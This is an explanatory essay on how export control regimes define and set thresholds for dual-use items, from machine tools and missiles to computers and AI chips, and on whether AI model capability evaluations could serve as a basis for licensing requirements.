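# How export control agencies classify emerging dual-use capabilities, and what this means for AI model evaluation

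## What export controls regulate and what AI evaluations measure

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, from states and groups they distrust. The hard cases are dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or weapons uses. For example, a nickel-lined valve can handle corrosive gas in a chemical works or in a uranium enrichment plant.

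General-purpose AI models raise the same difficulty, and governments have begun to apply export controls to them too. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department in June 2026 directed the developer Anthropic to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The reported concern was the models' skill at finding flaws in other people's software. Evidence about such skills comes from AI evaluations, which developed separately from export controls and use different terms.

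### Two ways to require a licence

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a licence as the bureau's authorisation for an export or other regulated activity. Most goods leave the country without one. Some of these would otherwise need a licence but qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions, such as a low value.

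The more familiar form of control is a list. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List (CCL), which describes items largely by their technical characteristics, and exporters compare their products with these descriptions. One entry covers valves that have a nominal size of 5 millimetres or more, have a bellows seal, and are made entirely of, or lined with, aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. A valve must meet all three conditions, so a 4-millimetre valve falls outside the entry regardless of who wants to buy it. A measurable property together with its threshold, such as a nominal size of at least 5 millimetres, is called a control parameter.

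*EAR Part 744*, a BIS slide presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, defines a catch-all control as a licence requirement for specific end users or end uses when the item would not otherwise need a licence. For example, under BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if it knows that the item will be used to design, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability of such use, which officials can infer from an exporter's wilful avoidance of the facts.

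BIS can also give an exporter this knowledge directly, by telling a single company under the same rule that a specified export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of weapons use. Exporters call the written notice an is-informed letter, and it requires no public change to the control list. The Entity List is a public counterpart that names people, organisations and addresses. A name can be added if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party takes part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

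Catch-all controls vary in scope. Tongele and colleagues explain that the licence requirement for military end users in Russia and Belarus covers every item subject to the regulations. The requirement for military end users in China covers particular CCL entries, including some high-performance computers, unless BIS informs the exporter otherwise.

A control list covers only what its drafters thought to describe. A catch-all control needs no such technical foresight, but it depends on somebody knowing who the user is and what the user intends. A company that serves an AI model to millions of people over the internet will often know neither.

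### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the other regimes

If only one country controls an item, customers may buy it from a seller in another country. Exporting states therefore coordinate their control lists, and for conventional arms and most dual-use technology they do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It succeeded COCOM, the Cold War committee through which 17 Western-aligned states had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. COCOM's members dissolved it in March 1994, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. The arrangement now has 42 members.

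The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement as voluntary. According to the arrangement's *About Us* page, the participating states agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Each state applies the lists through its own law and decides alone whether to allow a given transfer. An Experts Group works on the lists, and a plenary meeting, normally held every December, makes decisions by consensus. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all members, so any of them can block a change. China is not a member.

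Separate regimes cover weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee for nuclear items, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological items. The CCL draws on these regimes' lists and adds controls that the United States applies on its own. It has the same nine numbered categories as Wassenaar's dual-use list, plus a category 0 for nuclear and miscellaneous items.

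### Reading a control number

Each entry on the CCL has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The valve entry is 2A226. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the code, which breaks down like this:

| Character | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Category | Materials processing. Electronics is 3, computers 4, telecommunications and information security 5. |
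| A | Product group | Equipment, assemblies and components. B is test, inspection and production equipment, C materials, D software, E technology. |
| 2 | Reason for control | Nuclear nonproliferation. A 0 here means national security, 1 missile technology, 3 chemical and biological weapons. |
| 2 | Type of entry | In a nuclear entry, a 9 here (as in 2A290) would mark a control that the United States imposes alone. |
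| 6 | Sequence | A running number that separates the entry from its neighbours. |

An item may have several reasons for control, but the code shows only the one that ranks highest in a fixed order. The entry lists every reason with a column reference to the Country Chart, a table with countries in rows and reasons for control in columns. An X in a cell means the export needs a licence.

BIS gives a hypothetical example in which an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The item falls under a made-up entry, 2A000.a, which has national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit for this entry is $5,000. Another exception may be available, so the exporter checks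 its conditions. These steps use the item's specification, price and destination. They don't require anyone to find out what a buyer could do with the item, though the catch-all controls also apply.

*The Commerce Control List*, in the government's online text of the rules (eCFR), assigns the label EAR99 to items that are subject to the regulations but match no entry. Exporters can usually ship these items without a licence. Catch-all controls matter most for EAR99 items because no other control would stop them from reaching a weapons programme.

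### Commodity, software or technology

The regulations use "item" to mean a commodity, software or technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software and technology. Software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for tasks such as installing and repairing it, and it can take the form of a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. For a computer-controlled lathe, the machine is a commodity, the code that controls it is software, and the engineering drawings are technology. These categories have legal consequences. For example, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

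An AI model does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its core is a set of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. A file of numbers is hardly an article or a material. It resembles software because it runs on a computer, but a program is a sequence of instructions and the weights contain none. An ordinary, fairly short program reads them and does the arithmetic. The weights might count as technology, since they are information that anyone using the model needs. But technology usually means know-how that helps someone make or operate a thing, whereas the weights are the result of training, and an engineer cannot read them like a technical drawing.

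BIS once chose to classify model weights as technology. As the regulations stood in August 2026, its definition of model weights pointed to ECCN 4E091, where 4 is the category for computers and E is the group for technology. An agency can therefore settle a classification question by writing an entry, without making the underlying definitions fit any better.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) offers one explanation for the poor fit. It argues that AI systems have no hardware or software elements of their own that an agency could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing, and that existing controls already cover many of the parts. On its account, AI systems are distinctive in what they learn from data, so controls should concentrate on training data, above all personal data with uses in surveillance and targeting. It regards limits on releasing weights as largely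 futile. The diagnosis is more persuasive than the remedy, at least as a general basis for classification. Two models trained on much the same data can differ widely in ability because of their size or later training, and a description of the data would not distinguish them.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

Developers can release a model's weights openly or offer hosted access to the model. Anyone can download open weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the developer cannot take them back. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. The developer can close an account, watch for misuse, or switch the model off altogether, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 directive.

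Developers also add safeguards, which are measures that keep a deployed model from using an ability it has. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights, or they can add safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that screens requests and answers. In both cases the model usually keeps the ability. A user may be able to access it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards, and someone who holds the weights can leave off the filters and train the refusals away. Any description of a model as dangerous or safe therefore has to specify whether it means the model with or without its safeguards, a choice on which the valve entry gives an agency no guidance.

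### What an evaluation reports

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on defined tasks under stated conditions. The testers choose the tasks and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. They decide which prompts to write, which software tools to connect, and how much extra training and computing to use.

Developers test their own models, and the US and British governments have specialist bodies that also test models but don't issue export licences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

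In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they choose on the target; the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Another part simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

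The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do, so the comparison does not describe what a paying customer would get. The ExploitBench score comes from a single set of 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error. The one success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can break into a weakly defended network from start to finish, and that rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But if the testers had stopped after five attempts, they might well have recorded no success with the same model weights.

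Export control lists describe items by their properties, such as a valve's nominal size, which is the same whoever measures it. The result of an AI evaluation can depend on which team tried to make the model do something, what tools they used and how many attempts they made. The question is whether export control agencies can base list entries on such results and, if not, which other properties of a model they could use to decide when its export needs a licence.

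## Designed for, required for, capable of: how a list entry describes an item

Once drafters decide to control a kind of item, they have to describe it in words that identify particular products. Their wording determines whether an exporter has to prove what the maker knew or intended, or what the product can do.

### Wassenaar's selection criteria

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share a short set of criteria for choosing dual-use items. Negotiators approved a first version in 1994, before the arrangement existed, and the members amended it in 2004 and 2005. Under the main test, which appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), an item should be one of the "major or key elements" that a country would need to develop, produce, use or enhance military capabilities by itself. Military capabilities here means those on the arrangement's munitions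 list. States should also evaluate the item against four points:

- whether it is available from countries outside the arrangement (foreign availability)
- whether states can control its export effectively
- whether they can make "a clear and objective specification of the item"
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case Wassenaar should normally leave it alone, unless its purposes call for extra coverage or the two regimes have different concerns

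These criteria have no weights or thresholds, so two governments can accept all of them and still disagree about an item. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes the criteria alongside the current lists, which members agreed on in December 2025.

Two subsets of the dual-use list have stricter criteria. Items on the Sensitive List must relate directly to advanced conventional military capabilities, and their spread must threaten to significantly undermine the arrangement's objectives. The Sensitive List should not include materials and components in general commercial use. Items on the Very Sensitive List must be essential to the most advanced capabilities.

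A general-purpose AI model meets some of the Wassenaar Arrangement's criteria for dual-use items better than others. A model that can break into computer networks may well be a key element of a military capability. Help with pathogens would more naturally fall to the Australia Group, because the criteria include whether another regime controls the item. Foreign availability matters because Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 in China, which is outside the arrangement. States can require a licence for hosted access, but they have no practical way to control the export of weights that anyone can already download.

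Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that states can know whom to direct controls against, control the transfer of technology between countries, and define the items. The third is less secure than it looks because, as *Revising export control lists* (2018) points out, companies, regulators, other states and academics always interpret the lists in different ways. The objectivity of a specification is therefore a matter of degree, and a good specification lets people who read it differently settle the dispute by measuring something.

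### "Specially designed"

Many entries cover a named machine and the parts "specially designed" for it. BIS's *Part 772*, which defines the terms used in the US regulations, begins its definition of this phrase with an item's properties, although the wording suggests a test of intention. The definition has two steps, which practitioners call catch and release.

The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions in the entry. It also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item, so it would catch even an ordinary screw.

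BIS illustrates the first of these tests with a garage door opener. ECCN 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical means. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that activates another device, which somebody could connect to a charge. BIS places the opener outside the entry because its range is short and its encoding is less advanced than detonating equipment usually requires. The entry would cover a device with a longer range, encoding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps. Both devices could set off a charge, so the possibility of misuse alone does not make an item specially designed.

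The second step excludes some of the items that the first step covers. It applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. It releases screws, washers, springs and solder whatever their form. An official determination can also release an item, as can a close match with a part that manufacturers already use in an uncontrolled product. For example, BIS says a gasket is not specially designed for a tractor that the CCL controls only for anti-terrorism reasons if the gasket also fits a pickup truck that is in production and classified as EAR99.

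The other grounds for release depend on what the developer knew. A part qualifies if its developer expected it to serve both controlled products and products with no control beyond anti-terrorism. It also qualifies if the developer had only the less controlled products in mind, or no particular product or type of product. These grounds are available only if the exporter can show this with documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts.

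A general-purpose model would probably be released on the last of these grounds if it counts as software. Its developer can use marketing plans to show that it had no particular product in mind. But being general-purpose is not evidence that a model is harmless, since one trained to write and repair all kinds of programs may also become good at attacking them. The release step does not cover technology, so it would not apply to model weights if an agency classified them as technology, as BIS once did.

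Updates to a model can also be hard to classify. BIS does not treat a commodity already in production as new if an update only improves its reliability or maintainability. If the update changes its basic performance or capability, the new version counts as in development until it enters production. A pump manufacturer will usually know which kind of change it has made, but a model developer may not, because extra training meant to make a model more reliable can also improve it at tasks the developer wasn't targeting.

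### "Required" and "capable of"

Many entries for technology and software use the word "required", which BIS limits to the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. In its example, a product needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", so A, B and C are not controlled, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

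The definition thus limits control to whatever takes a product past the control threshold, and it is only as precise as the list entry it refers to. It works well when the threshold is a number, but some entries have no number. ECCN 9A610.a, for example, covers certain military aircraft specially designed for a military use, and the controlled characteristic is simply that the aircraft is "for military use". Any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft is therefore "required", however minor it is.

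It is difficult to say which part of an AI system corresponds to D and E. Suppose a small model with a set of hacking tools fails to complete a simulated attack, and a larger model with the same tools succeeds. The larger model's weights seem to be peculiarly responsible. But if the larger model fails without the tools, then by the same reasoning the tools are responsible, even though the system is the same and only the comparison has changed. To apply the definition, an exporter must also be able to separate the sensitive portion from the rest, and an ordinary weights file has no section for hacking or chemistry that a developer could hold back. "Required" would better suit a separate add-on, such as a small set of extra weights trained for one task.

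"Capable of" is broader. In entries that come from the missile regime, BIS treats it as equivalent to "usable in" and applies both to items that are suitable for a particular purpose, even if nobody configured, modified or specified them for it. For example, any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system. By contrast, "designed or modified" in the same entries describes items that were given properties during development to fit them for a particular application. Such items can still have other uses. BIS gives the example of a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which may also be used with corrosive fluids other than propellants.

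BIS's definition of "cryptanalytic items" mixes the two approaches. It includes equipment "designed or modified" to perform cryptanalytic functions, but software only has to be "performing" them, so a general-purpose model that recovers a secret key when a user asks it to seems to qualify. However, BIS defines cryptanalytic functions as those "designed to defeat cryptographic mechanisms" in order to obtain passwords, keys or other confidential data, and a developer could argue that it designed no such function. Both readings are reasonable, and no measurement would settle which is correct.

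### Machine tools: a test protocol inside the entry

ECCN 2B001 covers machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites, if the manufacturer's specifications allow for electronic numerical control. For most of these machines, the control parameters are the number of axes the machine can coordinate at once and its "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is how closely an axis returns to the same position when approaching from the same direction. In the eCFR text of August 2026, a milling machine that can coordinate five or more axes falls under the entry if at least one straight-line axis has a repeatability at or below the threshold for its length of travel. The threshold is 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for less than one metre of travel, 1.4 micrometres for one metre up to four, and 6.0 micrometres for anything longer.

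The builder's purpose hardly matters here, but the method of measurement does. A repeatability figure means little unless everyone obtains it in the same way, so the entry relies on a published standard, ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard calls for repeated measurements at each position, one axis at a time. BIS uses the better of the forward and backward results. A builder does not have to test every machine it sells and can instead establish a value for the model:

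1. Select five machines of the model.
2. Measure every straight-line axis on each machine under the ISO method.
3. Average the five results for each axis. The averages become the model's stated values.

Suppose the short axis on five machines of one model scores 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 micrometres. The average is 0.96, so this axis does not bring the model under the entry, although two of the five machines score 0.9 or lower. If an uncontrolled model comes within 0.7 micrometres of a threshold, the builder should have to reaffirm its accuracy every eighteen months. Under other notes, testers ignore measurement uncertainty. They also divide axes longer than two metres into two-metre segments and report the best result from any segment.

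Even for a physical quantity, the threshold depends on the edition of the test standard. ECCN 2B201, a related nuclear entry, sets a threshold of 4.5 micrometres for the positioning accuracy of turning machines under the 2006 edition of the ISO standard, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's figure is 6 micrometres under the 1988 edition. BIS treats the two as equivalent. An exporter who compared a measurement from one edition with a threshold from the other could easily misclassify a machine.

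A list entry can also require testers to measure an item's best performance instead of its performance in typical use. ECCN 2B006, which includes coordinate measuring machines, uses the accuracy figure for the most accurate configuration that the manufacturer specifies, with the best probe, stylus length, motion settings and environment. The tester also assumes "all compensations available", meaning every feasible measure available to the manufacturer for reducing systematic errors. This is close to what AI evaluators mean by elicitation.

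An entry for AI models could copy much of this structure, naming the test version, the tools, the number of attempts, how to combine results and the date by which the developer must repeat the test. The sampling rule would be harder to transfer. Five machines of one model differ because manufacturing is imperfect, so an average describes the production line fairly. Copies of the same weights are identical, but their results vary because models often give different answers to the same request and because testers differ in skill. An average over attempts may also be the wrong figure, because an attacker may need only one success, whereas someone machining a part needs the tool to be precise nearly every time.

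The best-configuration rule has a similar weakness when applied to models. A manufacturer's specifications list the probes and settings for a measuring machine, but nobody has such a list for a model, and users can connect a model to software its developer never considered. A model can also improve at a test after training on the test's questions, which a milling machine cannot do.

BIS defines "space-qualified" items as those designed, manufactured, or qualified "through successful testing" to operate more than 100 kilometres above the Earth. A successful test qualifies only the item tested, not others from the same production run, which is the reverse of the five-machine rule. A product that was not built for space may therefore meet the definition solely because someone tested it. A comparable rule for AI models would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, unless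 the law also required them to test.

### Rockets and drones: potential in place of purpose

For missiles, the drafters judged items by their maximum capability. BIS's definition of "missiles" includes rockets and unmanned aircraft capable of delivering a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. It expressly includes space launch vehicles, target drones and sounding rockets, which carry research instruments. A rocket that meets the payload and range thresholds is therefore covered even if its purpose is scientific.

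The figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose website lists the 2024 edition of its annex as current. The annex has two categories, and Category I contains the most sensitive items. Category II also includes complete rockets and drones that fall outside Category I but can reach 300 kilometres, according to the MTCR *Annex Handbook* (2017), a US government guide. Governments have more flexibility over exports of these systems.

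A manufacturer could try to stay below the limits by advertising a rocket with a heavy payload and a short range. The introduction to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), as reproduced in South Africa's regulations, requires officials reviewing an application to "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload". For example, if a rocket advertised as carrying 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres could also carry 500 kilograms for 320 kilometres, officials should consider that performance too, and it meets both thresholds.

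Makers have little choice in how they calculate range. For a rocket, they assume full tanks, a standard atmosphere without wind and the trajectory that goes furthest. For a drone, they use the one-way distance on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. In both cases they ignore operational restrictions and limits from telemetry or data links. A survey drone that loses contact with its operator after 100 kilometres and normally keeps half its fuel for the flight home is still classified by the full distance it could fly one way.

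Payload, which also has a detailed definition, is the total mass that the system can carry or deliver and does not use to maintain flight. For a cruise missile, it includes the munitions, the arming mechanisms, and any supporting structures and countermeasures, such as decoys, that can be removed without damaging the vehicle's structure.

This approach would favour testing an AI model without its safeguards, because it would treat them as operational restrictions. The US and British testers did something similar when they switched off system-level safeguards on the American closed models to compare them with Kimi K3. The case for ignoring restrictions is strong if a buyer receives the weights, because the buyer can remove the restrictions, just as a drone's owner can replace a data link. The case is weaker for hosted access, where the developer can keep the restrictions in place.

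A more basic difference is that an engineer can calculate a rocket's range from its fuel, thrust and weight, but no comparable calculation gives the best a model could do at finding software flaws. Test results are therefore only a lower bound, since a later team with better tools may get more from the same model. The trade-off rule is awkward to apply to models for the same reason. Range and payload have a known physical relationship, but no law of physics fixes how much a model's chance of success improves when a user spends more money and time running it more often or for longer.

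Another missile rule is easier to apply to AI models. According to the South African text, a system that contains a Category I item is also in Category I, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the item. By this reasoning, a program that installs a dangerous model's weights on the customer's computer should have the same classification as the weights. A hosted product that uses the model might not, because the customer cannot extract the weights. But the customer can still use the model's abilities, which a rule about components does not address.

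### Encryption: when a lock counts

A restriction that would not exclude a drone from an entry can exclude an encryption product. Manufacturers can ship a device with its encryption dormant and supply a licence key that switches it on. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, a guidance page on ECCN 5A002, explains that such a product is outside paragraph 5A002.a as long as the encryption is inactive and the activation mechanism is secure. Otherwise, the encryption controls apply.

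The definition covers only a mechanism that the manufacturer has built and tied to a single unit, or to one customer who may have several units. Examples are a licence key based on a serial number and a digitally signed certificate. A master password that worked for every customer would not meet the definition, so a product with only that protection could fall under the entry from the start.

The security condition was added later. BIS explains that, before the US rule that adopted Wassenaar's 2016 changes, a separate note released products with dormant encryption. The rule moved this release into the entry itself, which then covered encryption that was usable without cryptographic activation or had been activated. That text did not require the activation mechanism to be secure. Under the present guidance, the entry may or may not cover the same dormant function, depending on how secure the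 mechanism is, but the guidance does not specify how much effort the mechanism must withstand.

The CCL's machine-tool entry also takes technical limits into account. It excludes turning machines specially designed for making contact lenses, but only if the controller accepts part-programming data solely through ophthalmic software and the machine has no vacuum chucking. The exclusion therefore depends on both the maker's purpose and limits that would hinder the machine's use for other work.

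These are the closest parallels on the list to an AI safeguard. A developer could block requests to attack software by default and lift the block for customers whose identity and work it has checked. This would resemble an activation mechanism tied to one customer, and under the encryption rule the classification would depend partly on the mechanism's strength.

Dormant encryption resembles a safeguarded model capability only to a limited extent, because encryption is a separate function that the manufacturer can leave off while the rest of the device works normally. A model uses much the same skill to repair a program as to attack it, so the developer cannot switch the skill off without making the product worse for ordinary programmers. The safeguard therefore has to distinguish between requests, and a refused user can rephrase the request or conceal its purpose. A licence check either accepts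 a key or rejects it, whereas a safeguard may refuse a request 99 times and allow it on the hundredth. A jailbreak that one person discovers may also work for everyone else. An agency that borrowed the word "secure" would have to decide what failure rate to accept, and against how determined a user.

The rule would also apply only while the developer kept the weights private, since anyone with a copy can remove the refusals without a key. Under 5A002's logic, an open-weight model's dangerous abilities would count as active from the day of its release, even if its developer had carefully trained it to refuse.

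## How performance thresholds are set, designed around and revised

A numerical control parameter lets an exporter classify a product from its specification, but the number can stop doing its job. US controls on computers and AI chips have failed in three ways:

- Drift: ordinary products improve until they pass the threshold, so the control restricts goods that people can buy almost anywhere.
- Redesign: a manufacturer makes a version that stops just below the threshold.
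- Mismeasurement: the number does not track the use that worries the government.

An agency can correct drift by raising the threshold, but correcting mismeasurement requires a different formula. A higher threshold also lets manufacturers keep more performance when they redesign a product to fall below it.

### Computers: a threshold that kept moving

For more than a decade, US export controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance. Engineers calculated this figure from a machine's design, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An Intel 386, a common desktop processor of the late 1980s, rates about 6 MTOPS.

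The President set different thresholds for different groups of countries. China, Russia, India and Israel were in tier 3, the third of four groups. The table shows the level above which a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country such as China needed a licence.

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
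| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The threshold rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002 because ordinary products kept catching up with it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that the industry expected to sell a mass-market processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn of 2000. That rating for a single chip was close to the 1996 threshold for a whole computer for civilian buyers, and three times the 2,000 MTOPS at which military buyers in tier 3 had needed a licence.

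Officials set the August 2000 threshold slightly above 26,000 MTOPS, the rating of an eight-processor machine they expected to be widely available in early 2001. They used similar reasoning for the next large rise. As IT World Canada reported, the administration told Congress that machines with up to 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign customers would buy them elsewhere if American companies couldn't sell them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis.

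GAO objected that this method left out the military uses. US law required the President to address every militarily significant use of computers at the new level and to assess the effect on national security. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The President's August 2000 report covered only 22 applications. It also said there was little danger that most of the countries concerned would put such computers to military use, although the study behind it had found too little information to judge.

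GAO was right that the justification was thin, but officials also had a practical problem. Manufacturers expected to make some of these chips and systems by the tens of thousands each month, and no licensing office could track them all. A threshold based on availability marks the performance level above which control is still possible. That may be far from the level at which a computer becomes useful to a weapons designer, which the US government had not determined.

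### Many small computers instead of one large one

Raising the threshold also did not address clusters. By 2000, engineers could link ordinary computers into systems rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, without buying any machine that needed a licence. GAO therefore called the control on individual computers ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build clusters, but that clusters were harder to operate than to build because, without a vendor's software, staff had to do much of the work by hand. The control may therefore still have hindered less skilled users.

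The measure itself was also poor. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the machine fetched data from memory or moved data between its parts. In 1997, a group of government, industry and academic experts found that a delivered system's performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. GAO's *Export Controls*, published in 1998, noted that MTOPS indicated a machine's raw speed, not its performance on a given application.

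The Commerce and Defense departments rejected GAO's proposal for a panel of experts, saying they were already studying the matter. GAO later reported that a Commerce advisory committee convened a panel from government and industry to find a replacement for the measure.

The Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the replacement, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the change. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for video and sound. This overstated the processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and had more value for national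 security work.

To calculate adjusted peak performance, an engineer takes each processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientists use in simulations, and multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. The sum of the results is measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. A vector computer therefore reached the 0.75 threshold at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops, and any other computer reached it at 2.5.

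BIS described the 0.3 as a rough approximation. Officials had considered formulas that included memory or the links between processors, but these were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data, so they chose a cruder number that was easier to calculate. In setting the threshold, they weighed the government's own uses of supercomputers against foreign availability, including Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the President had still not fully met the law's requirements.

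Frequent revision also made the regulations inconsistent. In the same 2006 rule, BIS noted that the part of the regulations on processing licence applications still used a level of 500 MTOPS. BIS had overlooked this level each time it raised the main threshold.

### The October 2022 chip control and the A800 and H800

Sixteen years later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090, a new entry for the chips that train and run AI models. Exporting them to China now required a licence, which officials would presumptively refuse. BIS pointed to China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had weakened controls that depend on an exporter knowing the end use. A threshold avoids that problem because it applies to every buyer in the country.

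The 2022 entry covered chips that met two main conditions. The first was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was then widely used for AI, only just met both. Nvidia rated it at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and at a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

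Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. For the next generation, it made the H800 by cutting the H100's transfer rate from 900 to 400. The H800's processing score was more than three times the threshold, but the entry did not cover the chip because it also required a higher transfer rate.

The redesign did reduce performance when thousands of chips trained one model together, because the links between them were slower. But engineers could work around much of the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

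About a year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer-rate condition from 3A090 and replaced the old paragraph with two simpler ones. Both the A800 and the H800 then needed a licence, because their processing speed alone brought them under the entry.

The 2023 rule also shows the trade-off between speed and care in setting a threshold. Companies complained that BIS had consulted too little before the 2022 rule and had left them no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, so it imposed the control first and then used public comments and its technical advisers to revise the parameters. Acting first made sense for goods, because a chip is hard to recover once delivered, but it also gave manufacturers a published threshold to design around while BIS was still learning how to set it.

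### Working the sum for an H100 and an H20

The first measure in the revised entry is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The calculation uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. It leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The second measure is performance density:

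Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. Nvidia's specifications for the H100, in the version for large servers, and the later H20 give these results:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | 1,979 | 296 |
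| Total processing performance (× 8) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area in square millimetres | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

A data-centre chip falls under the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if it has either of these:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Paragraph 3A090.b covers less powerful data-centre chips that have either of these:

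- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92

The H100 exceeds the first threshold by a factor of more than three. The H20 falls under neither paragraph because its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, a margin of just over 1 per cent, and its density is below 3.2. Nvidia gave it a die the same size as the H100's but far less usable processing power, which lowers both figures.

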